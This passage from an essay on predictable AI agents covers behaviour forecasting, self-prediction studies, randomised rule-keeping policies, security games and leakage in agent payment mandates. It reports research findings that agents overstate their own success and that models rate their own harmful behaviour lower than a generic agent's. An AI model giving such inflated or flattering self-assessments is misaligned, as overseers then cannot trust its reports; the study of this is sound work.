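Expecting Deep Blue to win is a forecast of success. This is the third kind of foresight, distinct from a guarantee that an agent keeps a rule and from a forecast of its next move, and it is the kind *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is about. The client might learn, for example, that her agent has a 90% chance of getting a good price today. From that alone, she couldn't be sure that it will keep the mandate, and the rival couldn't predict the slot.

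An average success rate is a poor forecast of this kind. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. The first car's result depends mainly on how winding the road is, and the second's on how foggy it is. For the last two, simple predictors find no pattern. The first two cars are more useful because passengers who know the conditions can avoid journeys that will probably fail. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a car that always crashes is perfectly predictable.

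*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) estimates how often a new model will misbehave by having it continue conversations from real use. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, involving GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecast rates correlated with the later real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A correlation on this scale mainly reflects whether the forecasts got the order of magnitude right. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in only three of the nine cases where a behaviour's rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the eleven where it changed by more.

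Researchers may even be able to forecast an agent's success without running it. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) had 100 models each rate how natural the actions seemed in 500 recorded runs of household tasks. The runs came from two other models or, in some cases, from the model doing the rating. The pattern of a model's ratings strongly predicted its success rate on different tasks, while its average rating was a weak predictor.

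### How well observers predict a language model's choices

It is not obvious that language models, which are trained on text, hold stable beliefs and act on them as Bellot and colleagues assume. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether assuming that they do helps predict their answers. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

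For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They often stayed accurate when the subject area or the way of posing the decision was new to the predictor. Less capable models were harder to predict, because their choices depended only loosely on the inferred belief.

This result runs against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system, but it does not contradict Vinge's principle. The observer did not have to work out alone whether a patient was likely to be ill, because the model's other answers showed its judgement, whereas a spectator of Deep Blue has no such help in predicting the next move. The observer only had to predict a simple choice, usually between two options, which a consistent decision-maker makes by comparing its belief with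 a threshold.

Access to a model's internal workings can help too. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) describes a simple statistical readout that uses the numbers inside a model while it reasons to estimate how likely the final answer is to show a certain behaviour. The estimate indicates quite accurately which way the reasoning is tending, though it does not match the true probability exactly. Such a readout is available to an overseer who runs the model but not to an outsider who sees only its actions.

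Forecasts become harder further ahead because an agent's later actions depend on what it observes in between. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to forecast their own upcoming actions to improve their performance. Forecasting two steps beyond the current action worked best, and forecasting four made performance slightly worse. Someone who knows that the selling agent will act "as soon as the price rises above yesterday's close" faces the same problem, because they still have to forecast the price.

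A model that doesn't settle on one action can still be predictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) found that language models randomise poorly when a game rewards unpredictability.

### Models as forecasters of themselves

A simple way for an overseer to forecast an agent's actions would be to ask the agent what it will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with nine evaluations and twelve model configurations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each school or university subject. The model then had to estimate these rates. A correlation of 1 between the estimated and measured rates would mean that they rose and fell exactly in step, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the estimates didn't indicate where the measured rates were higher or lower.

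| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model's answer, after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
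| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself did not. A model's answers about itself matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, which suggests that it was drawing on general knowledge of AI assistants. Where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent. Larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small one. In tests with a long series of actions, the models saw only the opening situation, so the length of the task may explain part of their difficulty.

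Earlier evidence is more favourable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted this behaviour better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had access to information its behaviour did not reveal. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the competing explanation that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

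Training a model to forecast itself can also change its behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but their behaviour shifted, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

Agents are unreliable judges of their own success as well. In the most extreme case in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that had finished their tasks estimated a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding an agent for accurate confidence during training cut the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling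 a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, a distinction an overseer needs when deciding whether to let a particular run continue.

A more direct method is to run the model instead of asking it for an estimate. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that misjudge what they would have decided without seeing certain biasing information. The model sends the question, without that information, to a fresh copy of itself and reads the answer. An adversary who can query the same model with the same inputs can do this too. If the model's choice involves chance, repeated queries will show him how likely each action is, but not which one the agent will take on a given occasion.

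## How an agent can keep a rule and still hide its next move

An agent that leaves part of its choice to chance can hide its next move even from someone who owns a copy of it. But unrestricted randomness can make it break its rules. If the selling agent tossed a fair coin in each slot and sold on heads, it would keep its mandate in only 8 of 256 equally likely runs, or on one day in 32. To hide the agent's next move and still make sure it keeps the rule, a designer has to randomize only among runs that the rule permits.

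### Control improvisation

In *Control Improvisation*, Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017) turned this task into a mathematical problem. They were originally interested in programs that improvise jazz, which have to follow the harmony, stay recognisably close to the original tune, and avoid playing the same variation every time. Similarly, a patrolling robot must not hit obstacles, should keep roughly to a planned route, and should not be too easy to locate.

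The problem has three constraints:

- The hard constraint is a property that every run must meet. I is the set of runs that meet it, and |I| is the number of these permitted runs.
- The soft constraint marks some of the permitted runs as "admissible", meaning preferred. A is the set of admissible runs, and the agent must produce one of them with probability at least 1 − ε.
- The randomness constraint requires that no run has a probability above ρ.

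ρ is therefore a ceiling on the best-guess probability of a rival who tries to name the whole run. The full definition also allows a minimum probability for every permitted run. This is useful to software testers, who want every case to come up eventually, but an agent that only wants to hide its moves can do without it.

Whether any agent can meet all three constraints depends only on the number of permitted runs, |I|, and the number of admissible runs, |A|. Each permitted run has a probability of at most ρ, so together they have a probability of at most ρ|I|. This total must be 1 because the agent produces no other runs, so |I| must be at least 1/ρ. Similarly, the admissible runs together have a probability of at most ρ|A|. The soft constraint requires that probability to be at least 1 − ε, so |A| must be at least (1 − ε)/ρ.

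If both counts are high enough, a suitable agent is simple to build. When ρ|A| is 1 or more, the agent picks among the admissible runs with equal probability. Otherwise, it gives each admissible run probability ρ and divides the remainder evenly among the other permitted runs. The condition on |A| keeps this remainder at or below ε, and the condition on |I| keeps the probability of each of those other runs at or below ρ.

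Fremont and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes three binary digits. The hard constraint forbids two 1s in a row, which leaves five permitted strings: 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft constraint prefers strings that differ from 001 in at most one digit, so 000, 001 and 101 are admissible. (The string 011 is also close enough, but it breaks the hard constraint.)

Suppose the designer wants only admissible strings (ε = 0) and no string more often than one time in four (ρ = 1/4). This would take four admissible strings, but there are only three. The designer can either allow each string to appear one time in three or tolerate an inadmissible string one time in four. With ε = 1/4, the agent needs only (3/4)/(1/4) = 3 admissible strings. It writes each of these with probability 1/4, and the inadmissible strings 010 and 100 with probability 1/8 each.

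The same arithmetic applies to the selling agent. Suppose the client forbids sales in the first and last slots because prices swing most at those times. Six permitted runs remain, so ρ is at least 1/6. However the agent draws its slot, a rival who guesses the most likely one will be right at least one day in six. Drawing all six slots with equal probability achieves this minimum. The client's lock can still enforce the rule if it also rejects orders in slot 1 and makes its forced sale in slot 7 instead of slot 8.

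A preference may leave the agent just as hard to predict. If the client would like most sales to fall in slots 3 to 6, when trading is busiest, an even draw over the six slots already puts two-thirds of them there. If she insists on 80%, those four slots share a probability of 0.8, so at least one has a probability of 0.2 or more, and the rival's best guess is right at least one day in five, up from one in six. If she insists on 100%, it is right at least one day in four.

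With six slots, anyone can count the permitted runs. For longer runs, the difficulty depends on how the rule is written. Fremont and colleagues prove that a computer can count the runs and draw from them efficiently if a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check the rule by reading a run from beginning to end. For some more compact ways of writing rules, an efficient counting method probably does not exist.

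### Runs that an opponent can cut short

In the counts above, the agent alone decides how a run unfolds. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (Fremont and Seshia, 2018) adds an opponent who takes turns with the agent and may try to limit its options. An agent with many permitted runs may then still be predictable, because the opponent may be able to block nearly all of them. The relevant number is the width, the paper's term for how many permitted runs the agent can keep possible whatever the opponent does.

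One example is a counter that starts at 0 and must stay between −2 and 2. The agent and the opponent take turns, with two moves each, and every move raises the counter by one, lowers it by one, or leaves it unchanged. Of the 81 possible sequences of moves, 69 keep the rule. However, the opponent might always push the counter away from 0, and down when it is at 0.

If the agent starts by raising the counter to 1, the opponent raises it to 2. The agent must then lower it, or the opponent will push it past the limit on the last move, so this opening leaves only one permitted run. Starting by lowering the counter also leaves only one, for the same reason. If the agent leaves the counter at 0, the opponent lowers it to −1, and the agent can safely either leave it there or raise it to 0. The three openings therefore allow four runs in total, so ρ cannot be lower than 1/4, even though 69 sequences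 keep the rule.

Fremont and Seshia also applied the method to a simulated patrol drone on a 7 × 7 grid. The drone had to visit four places in 30 moves without colliding with another drone, and at least three-quarters of the time it could not visit any of the four twice. The lowest achievable ρ was 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so an observer has practically no chance of predicting the whole route.

Predicting the drone's next move is much easier than predicting its whole route. The drone moves in one of four directions, so the most likely direction has a probability of at least 1/4. Single moves can therefore be quite predictable even when ρ for whole routes is tiny. If an attacker only needs to know where the drone will be in a minute, the designer should limit the probability of each position at that time as well as the probability of each route.

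*Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) measures unpredictability step by step with causal entropy, which adds up how uncertain each of the agent's actions is, given only what has happened so far. In the paper's example, a regulator tests a new delivery drone by flying a second drone near it. The two must never collide, and the second drone should visit four houses within ten minutes with probability at least 0.8. Within these limits, it should be as unpredictable as possible so that the test covers many situations.

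How unpredictable the test drone can be depends on what the designer assumes about the new drone. If the designer assumes the new drone might do anything, the test drone has to keep clear of even the least likely manoeuvres, which leaves little room for variety. With a statistical model of how the new drone flies, the test drone can move more freely, but the 0.8 guarantee then depends on that model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method accepts a range for each uncertain probability, so a designer with little data does not have to pick a single figure.

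### Maximising entropy under a rule

In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018) look for the policy whose paths have the highest entropy among all policies that carry out a given task. They write the task in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A typical task is "always avoid the red squares, and eventually reach the target and stay there".

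Their procedure first translates the task into a small machine that tracks how much of it the agent has completed. It combines this machine with the map, so that each state records both where the agent is and what it still has to do. For example, being on a square before visiting a checkpoint and being on it afterwards are two different states, because different moves may be appropriate. The procedure then calculates how often the agent should take each action in each state to maximise the entropy while still completing the task. These frequencies determine the probabilities in the agent's policy. The calculation is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably.

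Often no policy is the most unpredictable, because the agent can always add entropy by wandering longer before it finishes. Savas and colleagues therefore limit the average time to completion. In one of their simulations, the fastest policy took about 14 steps and used only the shortest paths. When allowed an average of 60 steps, the agent used many different paths.

Another simulation measured how strict rules help an observer. In the first task, an agent only had to cross a grid to a target without entering any red square. Each of the next four tasks added one checkpoint for the agent to visit on the way, in a fixed order, so the fifth task had four. The agent completed every task with certainty. It could take an average of 33 steps, the minimum for the fifth task, though single runs could be longer.

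The observer knew the task and the probabilities of all the agent's moves. At each square, he asked yes-or-no questions about where the agent would go next, starting with the most likely square. If four squares are equally likely, he needs 2.25 questions on average, because ruling out three squares identifies the fourth. If only one square is possible, he needs none. Savas and colleagues added up the expected number of questions over the whole path.

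The entropy of the path and the number of questions both fell as the tasks became stricter, and the fourth and fifth tasks needed far fewer questions than the first three. With three or four checkpoints to visit in order, the agent had to follow an S-shaped path and had little time for detours, so it could vary its route only slightly. The agent also had 33 steps on the first task, but many more routes were possible within them.

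An agent can also trade reliability for unpredictability. In a third simulation, with 200 randomly connected states, no policy could complete the task with a probability above 0.75. As Savas and colleagues lowered the required probability, the agent's path became harder to predict. When they required only 0.5, the observer needed about twice as many questions as with an older method of randomising. Their method did better partly because it used the randomness in the environment as well as in the agent's choices.

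Maximising total entropy has a drawback for agents that work indefinitely. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2022) argues that the approach of Savas and colleagues essentially produces agents that are unpredictable at first but settle into a completely predictable routine. The paper instead maximises the long-run average entropy per step, which is a better goal for a guard who patrols the same building every night.

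### Why no single run can show unpredictability

Suppose one agent always sells in slot 4, and another picks a slot from 2 to 7 at random each day, with equal probability. Each makes exactly one sale a day in an allowed slot, so a monitor that checks one run at a time will pass both every day, even though the rival can predict perfectly when the first agent will sell.

A better monitor would not help, because unpredictability is not a property of individual runs. If the randomising agent is sure to pass a run-by-run check, then each of its six possible runs must pass, including the one with a sale in slot 4. That is the only run the slot-4 agent can produce, so that agent is sure to pass too, even though it is predictable.

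Unpredictability is a hyperproperty, as is the promise to sell by the close with probability 0.99. Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of allowed systems, where each system is a set of runs. An agent satisfies a hyperproperty only if the set of all runs it can produce is one of the allowed sets.

This difference matters when people turn a design into a program. A design usually leaves some choices open, and programmers settle them one by one, which computer scientists call refinement. Refinement preserves properties. If every run the design allows meets P, and the program can produce only some of those runs, then every run of the program also meets P.

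However, refinement can destroy secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a design that lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without specifying which. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on it. If a programmer implements the design by always outputting the secret bit, the system still does only what the design allows, but anyone who sees its output learns the secret.

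The selling agent can become predictable in the same way. Suppose the design allows a sale in any one of slots 2 to 7, and a programmer notices that fees are slightly lower in slot 4. If she makes the agent sell in slot 4 every day, any proof that the design keeps the mandate still applies to her program, but the rival can start profiting after watching for only a few days. An automatic optimiser that looks for the lowest-fee permitted slot could have the same effect without anyone deciding to give up secrecy.

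Some hyperproperties survive refinement. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those that still hold after some of a system's runs are removed. One example is the requirement that users without security clearance always see the same thing when they start from the same position. A breach requires two runs that start from the same position but look different to such a user, and removing runs cannot create such a pair. Unpredictability is fragile because it requires alternatives to exist, and refinement removes them.

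One solution is to write the randomness into the specification, so that programmers are not free to remove it. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* describes a general method for this, called "pop-refinement". The specification describes which programs are acceptable, rather than which runs are acceptable as in ordinary refinement, and each step rules out more programs. If the first specification accepts only programs that choose each slot with equal probability, every later one does too.

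### Guards whose positions give each other away

Even an agent that randomises well may reveal too much if an adversary can see part of what it is doing. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. An attacker knows how likely each arrangement of guards is and chooses one target.

If the attacker chooses target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 point if the target is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 points or loses 1. The defender's best plan against an attacker who sees nothing is to guard targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each, and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. The defender then averages 0 points whichever target is attacked. For target 1, the average is 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0.

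Different schedules can produce these probabilities. The simplest one puts the guards at targets 1 and 2 on two days out of three, and at targets 3 and 4 on the remaining day. Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard before he chooses. If it does, he knows that targets 3 and 4 are empty and attacks one of them, and the defender loses 1 point. If it doesn't, he attacks target 1, and the defender loses 2 points. The defender's average result is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × (−2) = −4/3.

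A second schedule uses all six possible pairs. The guards are at targets 1 and 2 with probability 10/27, at targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/27, and at each of the other four pairs with probability 4/27. Each target has a guard exactly as often as before. But when the attacker sees a guard at target 1, the probability that the other guard is at target 2 is only 5/9, and it is 2/9 for each of targets 3 and 4. Whichever of the three he attacks, the defender loses only 1/3 of a point on average. The defender's overall average payoff is 2/3 × (−1/3) + 1/3 × (−2) = −8/9.

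| Schedule | Chance of a guard at targets 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Defender's result if the attacker sees nothing | Defender's result if he sees target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed pairs | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | −4/3 |
| All six pairs | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always, plus one other | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The third schedule is the best possible if the defender knows that the attacker will see target 1. It keeps one guard there permanently, so the attacker learns nothing by looking. But this changes how often the other targets have a guard, and the defender is worse off than with the first two schedules if the attacker turns out to see nothing. Switching from the first schedule to the second doesn't make the defender worse off in that case.

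An overseer who checked only how often each target has a guard would find no difference between the first two schedules. They differ in how the guards' positions depend on each other. In *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2018) prove that some dependence is unavoidable when the number of guards is limited and all of them are always on duty. In the example, the other three targets have one guard between them when target 1 is guarded and two when it is not.

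Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the probability of a guard at each target unchanged and choosing the schedule with the highest entropy among those that produce these probabilities. The defender does not have to know which targets the attacker can see. This helps in practice because, as they point out, a defender who knew where the leak was could often stop it.

In simulated games with 20 targets and 6 patrollers, they compared this remedy with schedules designed for a particular leak. The leak-specific schedules were better when the defender knew exactly which target was leaking, though the maximum-entropy schedules came close. The maximum-entropy schedules were better when the defender was wrong about the leak, or when the attacker had tricked her into believing in one that did not exist. The maximum-entropy method also handled 300 targets within two minutes, while the method for designing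 schedules around a leak could handle only 25 to 30.

The benefit was also clear in simulated patrols, in which two patrollers moved among nine areas over nine periods. The attacker watched some of the areas in the first period and struck in the last. Even when he watched six of the nine, he did little better against the maximum-entropy schedules than an attacker who saw nothing. Against schedules from a standard method, he did better the more areas he watched. The maximum-entropy schedules worked best when the attack came long after the observation, because the patrollers' later positions then depended less on where they had started.

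The standard method is vulnerable because it uses few different schedules to save computing time. In simulations of air marshals on 100 flights, it used 53 schedules on average. The maximum-entropy method drew 100,000 schedules, of which 99,997 were different. Finding the maximum-entropy schedule is extremely hard in general, but Xu and colleagues found efficient methods for small numbers of patrollers and for marshals on round trips. At the time, a version for scheduling United States air marshals was being tested. The published results come from simulated games with random payoffs, in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

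### Checking the draw without learning it

The client now has to verify both that her agent keeps the mandate and that it draws its slot at random. If she checks the draw by asking for the slot each morning, the rival could bribe her, too, to learn it. She needs a way to check the draw without learning the slot until after the sale.

The simplest check is to look at past sales. With an even draw from six slots, each slot should come up about 42 times in a year of 250 trading days, with a standard deviation of about 6. An agent that used slot 4 on a quarter of all days would use it about 62 times, more than three standard deviations too many. If the draws are independent, the client can see the record of past sales without it helping anyone predict the next one.

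Counting how often the agent uses each slot can miss a predictable pattern, because an agent that sells in slots 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in strict rotation uses each one equally often. The client can catch this by also checking which slot follows which. But statistical tests are unlikely to catch the program described earlier that scrambles the date with a secret number. So even when the sales record looks random, the client cannot use it to prove that the rival is unable to predict the slots.

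The client can get a stronger assurance by taking part in the draw. The following procedure uses an idea that the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1981 for tossing a coin by telephone:

1. Before the market opens, the firm that runs the agent draws a number from 0 to 5 and a long random string. It sends the client a digital fingerprint of the two together. The fingerprint does not reveal the number, but the firm cannot later find a different number that fits it.
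2. The client draws her own number from 0 to 5 and sends it to the firm.
3. The firm adds the two numbers, subtracts 6 if the sum is 6 or more, and adds 2. The result is the slot. If the firm drew 5 and the client drew 3, for example, the agent sells in slot 4.
4. After the market closes, the firm reveals its number and the string. The client checks that they match the fingerprint and that the agent sold in the right slot.

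If the client picks her number uniformly at random, all six slots are equally likely, even if the firm always picks the same number. The firm can't choose its number to get the slot it wants, because it must commit to that number before it sees hers. If the firm also picks uniformly at random, the client can't work out the slot before the evening. Without the long string, she could compute the fingerprints of all six possible numbers and see which one matches.

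The firm could refuse to reveal its number on a day when it broke the procedure, so the client should treat a refusal as a breach. The procedure shows that nobody rigged the draw, but it can't stop the firm from telling the rival the slot, or show whether anyone who knew the slot leaked it.

### Can language models randomise?

The randomness in a language model may not be enough to hide an agent's next move. For each word, the model calculates a probability for every possible continuation, and the surrounding software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. But training determines the probabilities, and nothing ensures that they are even. Operators can also set the software to always choose the likeliest continuation, which removes nearly all of the randomness.

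*Do Language Models Mix?* found that models randomise poorly even in games that reward randomising, so developers should not rely on the model to make the random draw. In the share market, this weakness could lose a lot of money. If a model asked to pick one of six slots at random chose slot 4 on 40% of days, the rival could guess slot 4 every day and be right two days in five instead of one in six. If he had access to the same model, he could discover this bias by querying it repeatedly, without watching the agent.

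A filter that checks each action against the mandate would not catch the problem, since slot 4 is allowed. The client can avoid it by having ordinary software draw the slot instead of the language model, using a random-number generator or the procedure above, and pass the result straight to the lock. The lock then has to reject orders in every other slot, because a model that received the number only as a suggestion could still return to the slot it usually picks. The model can still do work that benefits from its judgement, such as reading the news and advising the client on which slots to allow.

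## When knowing the rule gives away the move

A published rule helps an adversary by shortening the list of actions he has to consider. If the client announces that the selling agent never sells in the first or last slot, the rival's list falls from eight slots to six, even though the client hasn't revealed today's slot. How much this helps him depends on what he can earn with the shorter list.

### What a leak is worth

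So far, a wrong guess has cost the rival nothing. In a real market he pays fees and the cost of borrowing the shares he sells, and the price may move against him. Suppose a right guess earns him 80 and a wrong one costs him 14. He has to choose a slot before the market opens, and the agent is equally likely to pick any of its permitted slots.

With eight slots, an attack earns the rival 1/8 × 80 − 7/8 × 14 = −2.25 on average, so he does better to stay out. With six, it earns him 1/6 × 80 − 5/6 × 14 ≈ 1.67, so he attacks every day. Yet the entropy of the agent's choice falls only from 3 bits to 2.58.

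Bits are a misleading measure here because they don't reflect when attacking becomes profitable. The rival breaks even when his chance of being right is 14/94, or about 15%. Banning only the first slot removes 0.19 bits and leaves seven slots. With a one-in-seven chance, an attack still loses 0.57 on average, so the ban doesn't help him. Banning the last slot as well removes another 0.22 bits, which raises his chance to one in six and brings him into the market.

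Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, proposed a measure that includes the stakes. Their field, quantitative information flow, studies how much an attacker can learn about a secret from what a system lets him see. They describe the attacker by a gain function g(w, x), which gives his earnings from guess w when the secret is x. If he assigns each secret x the probability π(x), the most he can expect to earn is

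V = max over w of Σ π(x) g(w, x),

where the sum runs over all possible secrets. The leak is the change in V when he learns something new. For the rival, the secret is the slot, and his possible guesses are the eight slots plus "stay out", which always earns 0. V is therefore 0 before the client publishes the ban and 1.67 afterwards.

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) calls this maximum the g-vulnerability and uses gains between 0 and 1. The rival's figures fit that range if we add 14 to each and divide the result by 94. A wrong guess then counts as 0, staying out as 0.149 and a right guess as 1. The rescaling doesn't change the best guess, but it affects how we can compare the two values of V. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues distinguish a leak measured as a difference from one measured as a ratio in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and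 their capacities*. The ratio is 1.12 on the rescaled figures but undefined on the original ones, where V starts at 0. The difference converts back to 1.67 in money, so it is the better measure for the client.

The same ban, with the same loss of 0.42 bits, can be worth more or less to different rivals:

| Cost of a wrong guess | Best expected gain, eight slots | Best expected gain, six slots | Leak |
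|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13.33 | 3.33 |
| 14 | 0 (stays out) | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 0 (stays out) | 0 (stays out) | 0 |

Gain functions can also describe an adversary who profits from coming close to the secret, from guessing one of its properties, or from having several tries. Suppose another trader needs to know only whether the block will come in the first or the second half of the day. The ban removes one slot from each half, so his chance of guessing correctly stays at 1/2 and the ban leaks nothing to him.

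Keeping the ban secret helps only for a while if the rival can see past sales. If the agent drew at random from all eight slots each day, the probability that it would use neither the first nor the last for 20 trading days is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%. After a month, he can therefore be fairly sure of the rule without being told.

### Forced moves

Some rules leave only one permitted action. Suppose the client adds a rule that overrides the others and requires selling at once if the price falls 5%. An overseer has good reason to like this rule because it limits her losses and the lock can enforce it. But if the price falls 5% while the block is still unsold, the agent must sell, and anyone who knows the rule can predict the sale with certainty.

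A rival who can push the price down can also choose when the agent sells. Early in the day, he sells the share until its price has dropped 5%. The agent then sells its block, which drives the price lower still, and the rival buys back. If pushing the price down costs him 30, he keeps 50 of the 80, compared with 1.67 from knowing the ban. The random draw no longer protects the agent, because the new rule overrides it.

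This weakness would barely lower the average entropy. If the price falls 5% by itself on one day in fifty, the rival faces 0 bits of uncertainty after the fall on that day and 2.58 bits on the other days, for an average of 2.53. But that average assumes the falls happen only by chance, and the rival can cause one whenever he likes.

Deadlines also create forced moves. So far, the rival has had to choose before the market opened. If he can instead watch for a large block going through, he can wait for the last permitted slot. With eight slots, the block is still unsold at that point one day in eight, and he is then certain to earn 80, which averages 10 a day. With six slots, he averages 13.33 a day. He can earn more by also attacking when two or three slots remain. The rival can use the same deadline that lets the client recognise a missed sale to work out when the agent will run out of alternatives.

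Other agents also act in public under rules that dictate what they do, such as a car that always yields to pedestrians or an index fund that has to buy a stock when that stock is added to the index.

### Three conditions for serious exploitation

Any agent that keeps rules makes some forced moves, and most of them do it no harm. An adversary can exploit them seriously when three conditions hold together:

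- In some situation the agent's permitted set is small, often a single action.
- The adversary can bring that situation about.
- His profit exceeds the cost of doing so.

The opponent in the counter game met the first two conditions by pushing the counter to its limit and leaving the agent one safe move. The rival who waits for the last slot cannot make that slot matter more often than chance allows, so he can earn income on only one day in eight.

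The 5% rule can meet all three conditions if few people trade the share, because a modest sale then moves the price. In a heavily traded share, pushing the price down as far might cost the rival 500, and he would leave the agent alone. If the client tied the rule to a broad market index instead of the share's own price, the rival probably couldn't trigger it.

The client could also enlarge the permitted set by letting the agent sell in one of the next three slots, chosen at random, after a 5% fall. A rival with one guess would then expect 1/3 × 80 − 2/3 × 14 ≈ 17.33, less than the 30 he spent pushing the price down. But in a real crash, the agent may hold her shares for up to two slots longer.

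### Spending limits that a seller can read

People are starting to let software agents shop for them, within limits set out in a signed permission called a mandate. A seller who can read the limit can use it to trigger a purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes a protocol that Google announced in September 2025, gives the sample instruction "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". An agent that follows this literally has to buy if the seller offers the shoes at $99.99. Changing the price costs the seller almost nothing, and the main risk is losing the sale to a cheaper competitor.

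A gain function can measure this leak. Suppose an item costs the seller $120, and the agent will pay any price up to its cap and has nowhere else to buy. The seller believes the cap is equally likely to be $150, $160, $170, $180, $190 or $200. At $150, the item is certain to sell and the seller earns $30. At $160, the seller earns $40 with probability 5/6, or $33.33 on average, and no other price earns more on average. A seller who can read the cap charges that amount and earns $55 on average, so the leak is worth $21.67 per purchase.

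Knowing the cap is less useful to the seller if the agent can buy elsewhere. Suppose competitors charge $150 and the seller knows the cap is $200. Matching the competitors earns a certain profit of $30, while charging $200 earns $80 only if the agent doesn't look around. Charging $200 is more profitable on average if the chance that the agent doesn't look around is above 3/8. The cap determines which prices the agent may accept, but it lets the seller predict the purchase only if the agent accepts every price the cap allows.

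Early AP2 mandates revealed more than current ones. *Agents of Commerce* describes the first version's "intent mandate", which set rules for the purchase, including price limits. A code comment in *a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a software library for the protocol, describes the shopping agent sending this mandate to the merchant's agent.

Version 0.2 splits the permission into two documents. The merchant receives a checkout mandate, for which AP2's *Checkout Mandate* specification lists constraints on sellers and items but not on price. The price cap and any overall budget go in a separate document, which AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification assigns to the provider of the payment credentials, the payment network and the merchant's payment processor to check.

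The protocol also hides individual entries within each mandate. The user's signature covers a scrambled fingerprint of each entry, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the agent to reveal only the entries that each check needs. A merchant can confirm that it is an approved seller without seeing which competitors are on the list. But it could still count the fingerprints, and a merchant that finds no competitors on the list has a reason to charge more. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore allows software to add decoy fingerprints.

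In the sample purchase from AP2's specifications, the agent has a $200 spending cap and the shoes cost $199. The merchant signs the price before receiving any mandate, so it cannot have based the price on the cap. But a merchant may act as its own payment processor, and the processor checks the payment mandate. In principle, such a merchant could read the cap, reject the payment and quote $200 at the next attempt. It could also remember the cap for later purchases under a recurring mandate. Any further sharing of mandates between companies is outside AP2's scope.

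The wider shopping protocol also affects whether a seller can see the cap. *AP2 Mandates*, an extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol, puts the payment mandate inside the checkout's payment token, so the seller's access may depend on whether its systems can open the token. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification for the same purpose, likewise sends the final payment details to the network and the final checkout to the merchant. In principle, both designs block the most direct leak, provided the companies keep the payment and merchant roles separate.

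### Bargaining agents with hidden limits

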